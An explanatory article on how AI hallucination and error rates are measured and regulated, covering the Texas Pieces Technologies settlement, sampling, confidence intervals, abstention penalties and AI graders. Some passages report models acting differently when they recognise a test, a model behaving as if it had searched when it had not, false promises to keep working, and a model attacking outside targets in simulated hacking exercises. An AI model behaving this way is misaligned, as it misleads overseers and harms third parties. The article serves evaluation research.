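The Texas case against Pieces Technologies was less clear-cut. The Dallas company's software drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, considered the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have violated Texas's deceptive trade practices law. Unlike the FTC in Workado's case, he did not publish a competing test result.

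A rate of one severe hallucination in 100,000 could refer to summaries or to sentences. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays. If the rate referred to summaries, at most about 54 of these would have contained a severe hallucination. If it referred to sentences, and a typical summary had 20, there could have been more than 1,000 severe hallucinations. The number would also depend on how serious a mistake had to be for Pieces to count it as severe.

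The September 2024 settlement deals mainly with this ambiguity. When Pieces advertises such a metric, it must clearly disclose how it defines the metric and calculates the result. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces must also warn customers about uses of its products that could harm patients. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement did not include any.

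Pieces told HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Neither side published a test that would settle the matter, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate was false, true under a narrow definition, or impossible to verify. Pieces also accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

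### Duties to publish and bans on deception

A ban on deception covers every kind of product, including those that no AI law mentions, and the authority enforcing it does not have to decide in advance what companies should measure. The FTC does not always have to prove that an advertised number is wrong, because it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A developer that advertises "98 percent accurate" without running any tests is breaking the law even if the number is right.

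The ban works less well on companies that say little. The FTC can act against a company that advertises a false figure for a bad AI detector, but probably won't act against one that just calls an equally bad detector "powerful". Strict enforcement might persuade careful companies to replace numbers with vague praise. An unhelpful figure, such as OpenAI's 52.5 percent reduction in hallucinated claims, is also hard to challenge if it is true.

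A duty to publish applies even to companies that would prefer to keep quiet, and it can require details an advertiser would omit, such as results for different groups. But it needs a regulator willing to check and punish. The EU's planned penalties are much heavier than any in the two American settlements. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider that fails to declare its system's accuracy properly could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Giving false information to a regulator carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover.

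Companies in the EU will be subject to both kinds of law, because EU consumer law also bans misleading claims and lets authorities demand evidence for them. Having both seems better than having either alone. A company that only had a duty to publish could put a true figure in its instructions and a false one in its advertisements. If the law only banned deception, companies that expected to look bad could publish no figures at all. Both kinds of law depend on someone being able to test the product independently, as the 53 percent result for Workado's tool shows.

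### Should the law require a common metric?

None of these rules makes every developer report the same measure. The main argument for a common metric is that buyers can't compare products without one. Developers currently choose their own questions, marking rules and denominators, and have an obvious reason to choose ones that make their products look good. A small hospital or business can't afford to repeat the tests. The law already standardises some figures in other fields, such as the fuel economy of cars. A common definition would also make false claims easier to prove. If Texas law had defined a severe hallucination and specified the denominator, Pieces and the attorney general could have argued about evidence instead of what the number meant.

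The main objection to requiring the same measure for every AI product is that these products do different jobs, and a measure that suits one can be misleading or meaningless for another. Suppose two of every 100 patients on a ward develop sepsis. An alert that never goes off is right about the other 98, so its accuracy is 98 percent. A second alert catches both cases but raises five false alarms, so its accuracy is 95 percent. If the law required companies to publish only accuracy, the useless alert would look better to hospitals. Doctors need to know how many cases an alert misses and how many false alarms it raises, but neither number would mean much for a program that drafts letters.

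A compulsory metric would also give developers a strong reason to improve their score on it, whether or not the product got better. Laws change slowly, but an AI test can become too easy within a year or two. If a legislature had written a popular 2024 test into law, companies might now have to publish scores that barely differ. The tests would also be a greater burden for small developers than for Google or OpenAI.

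In the United States, companies could also challenge a reporting requirement on constitutional grounds. Courts generally allow the government to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products. A count of wrong answers on a fixed test would probably qualify, but a "truthfulness score" might not, because the company could argue that the government was forcing it to endorse a disputed judgement about its product.

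These objections apply much more strongly to a single number for all AI than to common rules for one type of product. Regulators could require every maker of sepsis alerts to report missed cases and false alarms in the same way, and every maker of a question-answering system to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Developers could still publish other results. The AI Act allows for such rules. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, and standards organisations are working on the details. If they finish before December 2027, the first accuracy declarations from rival providers may be comparable. Otherwise, each provider will have to choose its own measure and justify it in its technical file.

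## Which cases should the figure be based on, and how many?

A published error rate describes the cases in the test set. Whether it also tells users how often they will meet an error depends on where the tester got those cases, and its precision depends on how many there were. Testers have four main sources:

| Source of cases | What they can estimate | What they can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random production traffic | How often users of a product currently meet an error | Errors too rare to turn up in the sample; performance on uses that people haven't tried yet |
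| Questions written by experts | Knowledge or skill in a chosen subject | How often users meet an error |
| Deliberately hard cases | Whether a system still fails where earlier ones failed | How often users meet an error |
| Cases that users flagged | Whether a system repeats mistakes that people noticed | How often users meet an error; mistakes that nobody noticed |

Experts who write questions can also supply the answers, which makes marking easier. But they also decide how difficult the questions are, which can largely determine the score. OpenAI tests its models on four versions of HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with a marking scheme. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5 out of 100 on one version, 64.7 on the version for clinicians, 58.3 on the original and 36.6 on the hard one. The ranking of two models can also change between versions. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, scored slightly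 higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the clinicians' version but three points lower on the hard one, where its answers were much shorter. A patient can't tell from any of these scores how often ChatGPT will give bad advice.

### Hard cases and ordinary use

Models can fail far more often on hard cases than in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares OpenAI's tests on hard prompts with the same models' behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. It mostly tracks misconduct rather than factual errors, but the sampling problem is the same. GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's harassment policy on 21 percent of the hard prompts and in 63.4 of every 100,000 production responses, a rate about 330 times lower.

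OpenAI had chosen the hard prompts because earlier models failed on them, so failure rates on these prompts wouldn't be expected to match those in production. Williams and colleagues checked whether the hard prompts still predicted the direction of change in 13 cases where the production rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. They did so in seven cases, about as often as a coin toss would. For example, GPT-5.1 helped with violent wrongdoing more often than GPT-5 on the hard prompts (4.1 percent against 1.8), but less often in production (19.7 times per 100,000 responses against 35.2). Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any hard prompt, so the prompts couldn't have shown a change in either direction.

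The researchers had more success with ordinary conversations. They took a random sample of conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. This "deployment simulation" predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases. It was less good at predicting the rate. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

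Another advantage of real conversations is that a model is less likely to recognise them as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge transcripts, it classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each conventional test as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real conversations. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its published figure will overstate how well it performs for users.

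### OpenAI's test of flagged conversations

OpenAI has moved away from using ordinary conversations to measure factual accuracy. It still used them for GPT-5.2, in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The thinking version made a major error in 5.8 percent of its responses, according to Aigazine's summary of the card. A ChatGPT user could take that as a rough estimate of how often they would encounter one.

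The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, has only one test in its chapter on hallucinations. OpenAI took de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It then measured whether the new model's response contained any factual error and whether it repeated the reported error. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement was greatest at the settings where the models reason least. The card shows the rates in a chart, and its text doesn't give the number of conversations.

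OpenAI says it chose these conversations because they were especially prone to hallucination. It expects their error rates to be much higher than those in production and warns readers not to interpret them as production rates. The warning is clear and appears beside the result. But the chapter gives no production rate, so readers learn only that Astra is better than its predecessor, as with GPT-5.5 Instant.

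Flagged conversations are useful because they contain mistakes that users ran into and cared enough about to report. However, users can flag only what they notice. Someone who knows history may report a wrong date for a famous battle, while a patient may be unable to recognise a wrong drug dose. Users can also flag a correct answer because they believe something false.

Comparisons between models can also mislead, because the test consists of conversations in which an earlier model made a mistake. Suppose two models each get 5 percent of ordinary questions wrong, but not the same ones. On a test made up of the first model's mistakes, the first model will score very badly and the second very well, although neither is better. OpenAI acknowledges this effect elsewhere in the card, in a test of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6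 Sol to do badly because it had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. For the hallucination test, it identifies the models that users complained about only as "prior models", so readers can't tell how much of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from this selection.

The same test was the only one in the hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. It also has its own page in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update from OpenAI. OpenAI's main findings for GPT-6.2, from November, include no factual error rate.

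OpenAI can estimate production rates. For the July card, it used deployment simulation to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. It also forecast a rate for "fabricated facts", but noted that its AI grader was less precise for that category. The category is also much narrower than factual error. Williams and colleagues found fabricated facts in about 0.27 percent of GPT-5.2's production responses, far below the 5.8 percent with a major error.

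### Privacy limits

Normally only the developer can sample production traffic, and even it can't use all of it. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, other companies' apps that run on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. Their figures therefore describe the text chats of consenting consumers. A law firm that uploads contracts to ChatGPT Enterprise would learn little about its own error rate from these figures. If people tend to use Temporary Chats for embarrassing medical questions, the sample will also contain too few of those questions.

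Outside testers need a substitute for production data. One candidate is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with production. The estimates were within a factor of about three of the production rates on average. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one, but not to help a buyer choose between products with error rates of 4 and 6 percent. The estimates were much worse for six types of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. These included fabricated facts, so WildChat doesn't yet look like a good basis for estimating factual errors.

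### Test questions in the training data

If a model has seen a test question and its answer during training, it may answer correctly from memory and still fail on a new question of the same kind. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7 percent on ExploitBench, a public test that asks models to write attacks based on known software flaws. On OpenAI's internal version, which used flaws from June to August 2026 that the model was less likely to have seen, its best success rate was 5.5 percent. OpenAI believes that such leakage may have inflated the public score.

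We can't attribute the whole 76-point gap to leakage, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit and the public test also measures progress short of a full attack. Still, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 31.5 percent of the newer flaws. Anyone who relied on the 81.7 percent figure would have greatly overestimated how well GPT-6 Sol could exploit recent flaws.

Testers can prevent questions from leaking into a model's training data by keeping them private or by writing new ones for every test. Private questions are harder for outsiders to check, and scores on new questions are harder to compare with earlier scores. Users' conversations can leak as well, because the ones available for testing come from users who let the developer use their data to improve its models. The developer therefore has to keep the test conversations out of the training data.

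### Reweighting

A tester who knows the make-up of the traffic can use a test set with a different mix and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 90 percent of the questions that a chatbot receives are routine and 10 percent are hard, and it gets 2 percent of the routine ones and 20 percent of the hard ones wrong. A test with 500 questions of each type will find about 10 errors among the routine questions and 100 among the hard ones, an error rate of 11 percent. Users will meet errors much less often, because most of their questions are routine. To estimate their rate, the tester multiplies each error rate by that type's share of traffic and adds the results:

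0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

A simple random sample of 1,000 questions would also give a figure of about 3.8 percent, but it would include only about 100 hard questions. The margin of error for hard questions would be about 8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 in the half-and-half test. The combined figure has a margin of about 1.2 points in both designs, so in this example the half-and-half test gives a much more precise estimate for hard questions with almost no loss of precision overall.

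The 3.8 percent figure depends on the traffic shares. If 15 percent of questions are hard, the correct figure is 4.7 percent. A lawyer who asks hard questions half the time will see an error rate of 11 percent, the figure that was wrong for the average user. A developer should therefore publish the error rate and traffic share for each type of question as well as the combined figure, so that buyers can work out the rate for their own mix of questions.

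Reweighting needs a random sample within each type. It can't turn the results of OpenAI's flagged conversations into a production rate, because nobody knows what share of errors users flag, and weights can't account for the errors that nobody flagged. Hard prompts that a developer chose because an earlier model failed on them have the same problem. Williams and colleagues tried to convert scores on hard prompts into production rates, using the relationship between the two for older models. Deployment simulation came closer to the actual rates in six of nine categories, a modest advantage. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely and then correcting for the oversampling, as in the example.

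### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a tester takes 1,000 production cases at random and finds 42 errors, a rate of 4.2 percent. Another 1,000 cases would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an error rate p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an error rate of 4.2 percent on 1,000 cases, that is √(0.042 × 0.958/1,000), or about 0.63 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 3.0 to 5.4 percent. Wilson's method, which works better when errors are rare, gives 3.1 to 5.6 percent. If the test were repeated many times on new samples of cases, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

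Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The tester would need about 6,200 cases to reduce it to half a percentage point. The interval covers only random sampling error. If the grader makes mistakes or the cases don't resemble real traffic, a bigger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the resulting error.

When errors are rare, the precision of an error rate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of cases. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated the model's responses to 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. An AI monitor flagged 34 of them for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those 34 flags are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.09 percent, but the drop from 73 is unlikely to be due to chance. Another test, for GPT-5.6, checked whether a monitor could spot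 false promises to keep working in the background. Each result was based on only two to five such promises, and OpenAI called the apparent decline "highly uncertain".

To compare two models, a reader also needs to know whether they answered the same questions. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the first makes 42 errors and the second makes 30. If the first model also got all 30 of those questions wrong, the models differ on only 12 questions, and the second model got all 12 right. Chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 2,000 tries. If the models have no errors in common, the split is 42 to 30, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The error totals are the same in both cases, so developers should also report how many questions only one of the models got wrong.

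### When a test finds no errors

A test that finds no errors puts an upper limit on the error rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all have no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who finds no errors in 1,000 cases can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 percent.

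By this rule, a tester needs about 300,000 error-free cases to support a rate of one in 100,000, which is what Pieces advertised for severe hallucinations. If the tester finds a single error, the requirement rises to about 474,000 cases. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to calculate that a fault with a true rate of 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in their 100,000 conversations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

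The 3/n limit applies only to cases like those in the test. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target nearby that the model was supposed to leave alone. Astra never attacked it. The same card also covers simulated exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra wasn't told whether internet access was allowed. In those exercises, it took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, a 12 percent rate that could not have been predicted from the zero in OpenAI's test.

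### Related questions and repeated runs

These formulas assume that every case provides separate information, but test questions often come in groups. A tester may ask ten questions about one document, or take twenty responses from one user's conversations. If the system misunderstands the document, it may get several of the ten questions wrong for the same reason.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the system always gets the whole group right or the whole group wrong. With ten questions on each of 100 documents and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 1,000 questions give only about as much information as 270 independent ones. The interval around an error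 rate of 4.2 percent widens from 3.1–5.6 percent to about 2.4–7.3 percent.

Grouping also weakens the 3/n rule. For example, 300,000 error-free sentences might come from 15,000 hospital summaries of 20 sentences each. If errors tend to cluster in the same summaries, the sentences are equivalent to between 15,000 and 300,000 independent cases, so the upper limit on the error rate could be as high as one in 5,000 instead of one in 100,000.

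Testers also put the same question to a model several times, because its answer can vary. This averages out chance variation in the answers, but it doesn't add any questions. Suppose a model gets the same four questions out of 100 wrong in each of ten runs. Four errors in 100 questions give an interval of 1.6 to 9.8 percent for the error rate. Treating the 40 errors in 1,000 answers as if they came from 1,000 separate cases would wrongly narrow that to 3.0 to 5.4 percent. If a tester can collect 1,000 answers and wants to know the error rate, it is usually better to ask 1,000 different questions once each. Repeated runs are more useful for finding out whether a user who asks again will get the same answer.

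## How are answers marked right, wrong or unanswered?

After choosing the cases, a tester has to mark the system's answers. A chatbot's response often contains several factual claims, so the tester can count either the wrong claims or the responses with something wrong in them. OpenAI did both when it tested GPT-5 on ChatGPT production traffic, with web browsing available:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
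|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

gpt-5-main's error rate was 26 percent lower than GPT-4o's when measured by claims and 44 percent lower when measured by responses. A company could truthfully advertise either figure for the same improvement.

The table implies that GPT-4o made nearly eight claims per response and that about one of them was wrong. If errors were spread randomly across claims, about two-thirds of its responses would have contained at least one. OpenAI found a major error in only about a fifth, presumably because many errors were minor and others occurred together in the same response. The response-level rate therefore depends heavily on what the grader counts as major. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted responses with any factual error, so that rate wouldn't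 be comparable with the GPT-5 figures even if the conversations had been equally hard.

A developer can lower either rate without making the system more reliable. Padding responses with easy true statements lowers the claim-level rate. If one of a response's five claims is false, adding five obvious truths cuts the rate from 20 percent to 10. Saying less lowers the response-level rate. Brevity may explain some of gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o, because it made 13 percent fewer correct claims per response. Brevity can't explain much of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3, because it made nearly as many correct claims and its response-level rate was 78 percent lower. Readers can check this only because OpenAI also published the number of correct claims.

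Someone who follows a whole response, such as instructions for fixing a boiler, will usually care more about the response-level rate. An editor who checks every statement can use the claim-level rate to estimate how many corrections to expect. Some work needs a stricter rule than either. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of legal work in which a task gets no credit if the system's work contains even one material hallucination.

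### Wrong answers divided by what?

Abstentions complicate the error rate further. Suppose a system gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines the other 360:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40/1,000 | 4% |
| Questions it attempted | 40/640 | 6.25% |
| Responses that were not right | 40/400 | 10% |

Artificial Analysis now uses 3,000 questions in its AA-Omniscience test. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect responses divided by the number of all responses not graded correct. A system therefore lowers its rate when it gives a partial answer instead of a wrong one.

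According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. So it got about 12 percent of the questions wrong, which is roughly 13 percent of the questions it attempted and 57 percent of the responses that were not right.

Some news reports use the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, which under that definition would add up to 142 percent of the answers. The right denominator is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it got about 40 percent of all the questions wrong, which fits the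 net score of 13 in the same article. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model hallucinated at 4.2 percent "on factual questions". Voss also puts the model among those that got at least 45 percent right, so it got at most about 2.3 percent of all the questions wrong.

Even readers who know the denominator may misinterpret a change in the rate. In September, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, up nine points from 63.6 percent for Fable 5. But the share of questions the model got wrong rose by less than two points, from about 22 to 24 percent, and the share it got right rose by the same amount. The extra right answers made the denominator smaller, which accounts for more than a third of the nine-point increase.

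The hallucination rate can rise even when a system only improves. Suppose the system with 360 abstentions learns the right answers to 160 of those questions and changes nothing else. It still gives 40 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 10 percent (40/400) to 16.7 percent (40/240).

This matters for the overall index that Artificial Analysis publishes, which gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. If a model with Fable 5.2's results learned the answers to 30 questions that it used to decline, its accuracy would rise by one point, which would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 60 percent, which would subtract 0.14 points, so its score would fall even though it knew more. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly doesn't have this flaw, and readers can calculate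 it if the tester publishes all the counts.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Under plain accuracy, a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero. If a system has a probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average, which is more than abstaining scores, however small p is. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

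This is the core of the explanation for why hallucinations persist in OpenAI's 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate". Models first learn to imitate text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in the training text, the paper predicts that a model at this stage will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but its accuracy would fall because it would no longer get some of them right by luck. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to keep the one that guesses.

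The paper examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI therefore doubts that another hallucination test would help much and wants the main tests to change their scoring.

One remedy is to deduct L points for a wrong answer and leave an abstention at zero. The average value of answering is then

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants a system to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t can set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

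L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent a penalty of 3, and 90 percent a penalty of 9. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 75 percent as 2. The net scores of Artificial Analysis and Anthropic are equivalent to a penalty of 1, so guessing still raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50 percent.

The penalty makes a big difference to OpenAI's o4-mini, which got 75 percent of short factual questions wrong, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which got 26 percent wrong. Per 100 questions, they would score:

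| Threshold | Penalty | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain accuracy) | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 90% | 9 | −651 | −212 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But nobody had told the models about a penalty, and they might have declined more questions if they had known.

*Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that the penalty formula is a rescaled version of a rule that Chow published in 1970 for systems that can decline to decide. OpenAI's newer proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself, as some human exams do in their instructions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call this an "open rubric" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper published in *Nature*. They also describe an equivalent rule that may be easier to understand,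 in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns nothing. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75 percent.

Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With no stated rule, this method cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under the open rubrics, the method outscored the ordinary model at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less relevant because the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers in that case instead of abstaining.

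### Objections to penalties

A stated penalty doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it. The four models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the double-checking they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. Those scores are fair if a wrong answer really does that much harm, but a leaderboard won't help many buyers if a program that always prints "I don't know" beats the leading models. Testers would still need to publish accuracy next to the penalised score.

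Models may also abstain more for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have produced more abstentions, but the rate changed by less than one percentage point. Without the line, some models made inconsistent decisions on up to 40 percent of the questions, for example by declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them how likely a given answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers.

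The *Nature* study suggests that larger models do somewhat better. However, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept giving wrong answers when the stated penalty far outweighed the reward. A system can fail because it doesn't adjust for the penalty or because it misestimates its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the scoring rule only provides an incentive and doesn't give a model its true probability of success. It is also hard to train one model to obey any threshold a user might choose. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier attempts that failed and proposes a different training method.

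These results count more against the hope that open rubrics will fix hallucinations than against using the rubrics in tests. Customers should know if a model ignores a stated penalty. But a tester who publishes only the abstention rate can't show whether the model followed the rule. Moon recommends also reporting whether the model's decisions to answer or abstain change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

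Choosing the penalty for wrong answers is also difficult. As Kalai and colleagues note, a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. No single penalty suits both, and the ranking of two models may depend on which penalty the tester picks. Stating the penalty in the test makes the test fair to the models, but does not make the penalty right for every reader. If the tester publishes the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can apply their own penalty, although the model might have answered differently if the test had stated that penalty.

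The three categories are also crude. OpenAI itself calls them a "false trichotomy", because a date that is one day off gets the same mark as an invented drug dose. They leave no obvious place for a hedged answer, a request for clarification or a response that omits a doubtful detail. If a chatbot replies, "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1987", and the year was 1988, one grader might count that as an error and another as an abstention. Moon scored one of the small models, OLMo 3, in two ways, with one point for a right answer and minus three for a wrong one. One method used an AI grader to recognise abstentions, and the other looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. The scores differed by 0.309 points per question, of which 0.273 came solely from the difference in how abstentions were recognised.

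### Mistakes by AI graders

AI models now mark many tests because having people read thousands of answers is too slow and expensive. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers, or 4 percent, are wrong, and an AI grader catches 80 percent of the wrong answers but also flags 3 percent of the correct ones. It will flag 32 wrong answers and about 29 correct ones, so the published error rate will be about 6.1 percent, and nearly half of the answers counted as errors will be correct.

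If e is the true error rate, c the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake, then

published rate = c × e + f × (1 − e)

With this grader, even a perfect system would have a published error rate of 3 percent. If a developer halved the true rate from 4 to 2 percent, the published rate would fall by only a quarter, from 6.08 to 4.54 percent. When errors are common, the published rate would be too low instead. A system that is wrong 30 percent of the time would have a published rate of 26.1 percent, because the grader would mark more wrong answers as right than right answers as wrong.

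A tester who knows c and f can work backwards:

e = (published rate − f)/(c − f)

In the example, that is (6.08% − 3%)/(80% − 3%), or 4 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The tester estimates c and f by having people mark a sample of answers and comparing their marks with the grader's.

The human sample adds its own uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes it. If people had marked 100 wrong and 500 good answers to measure the grader in the example, the corrected rate would be 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.7 percent. The uncorrected rate's interval is narrower, from 4.6 to 7.6 percent, but doesn't contain the true rate.

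More AI grading can't remove this uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a weaker grader, getting an interval narrower than 10 points took about 200 human-marked answers, even with an unlimited number of AI-marked ones. When errors are rare, as in the 4 percent example, mistaken flags on good answers cause nearly all of the uncertainty about the grader, so checking more good answers helps more than checking more wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that people first check a small sample of each kind, then use the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks.

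*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a bad grader and that the intervals can widen sharply. This happens because the formula divides by the difference between the share of wrong answers the grader catches and the share of good answers it flags. If those shares are 50 percent and 30 percent, the tester has to divide by 0.2, which multiplies any chance error in the published rate by five.

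Testers who measure a grader's accuracy once and apply the same correction to every model are assuming that it marks all of them equally well. Suppose the grader catches 80 percent of one model's mistakes but only 60 percent of a newer model's, because they are subtler. If both models are wrong 4 percent of the time, a tester who assumes 80 percent for both will calculate an error rate of 3 percent for the newer model and report an improvement that didn't happen. Testers can guard against this by having people mark some answers from each new model.

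Recent AI graders do well on short factual questions. Moon compared three graders with checked labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. The labels weren't purely human, because a Claude model was the second rater. An AI grader from the Qwen family agreed with the labels on 97.1 percent of the replies, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 95.4 percent, and a program that looked for matching text on 83.8 percent. Two of Moon's main results changed when the text-matching program replaced the AI grader.

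If only 4 percent of answers are wrong, a grader that passes every answer will agree with people 96 percent of the time. Testers should therefore publish the share of wrong answers the grader catches and the share of good answers it flags, rather than overall agreement. They should also name the grader. Surge AI created a test of questions about long PDF documents. It and Artificial Analysis both run the test, but they use different graders and prepare the documents differently. Artificial Analysis warns that their scores are not directly comparable.

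### How longer answers score higher

Some tests award points for what a response contains instead of marking it right or wrong. For HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI uses, doctors listed what a good response should do or avoid. A longer response has more chances to earn points, so a developer could raise the score by making the model wordier, even if patients found the answers less useful.

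In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. A HealthBench response of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Longer responses lose 2.99 points per 500 additional characters, on a scale of 0 to 100, and shorter ones gain at the same rate. The adjustment reverses the order of some models:

| Model | Raw score | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
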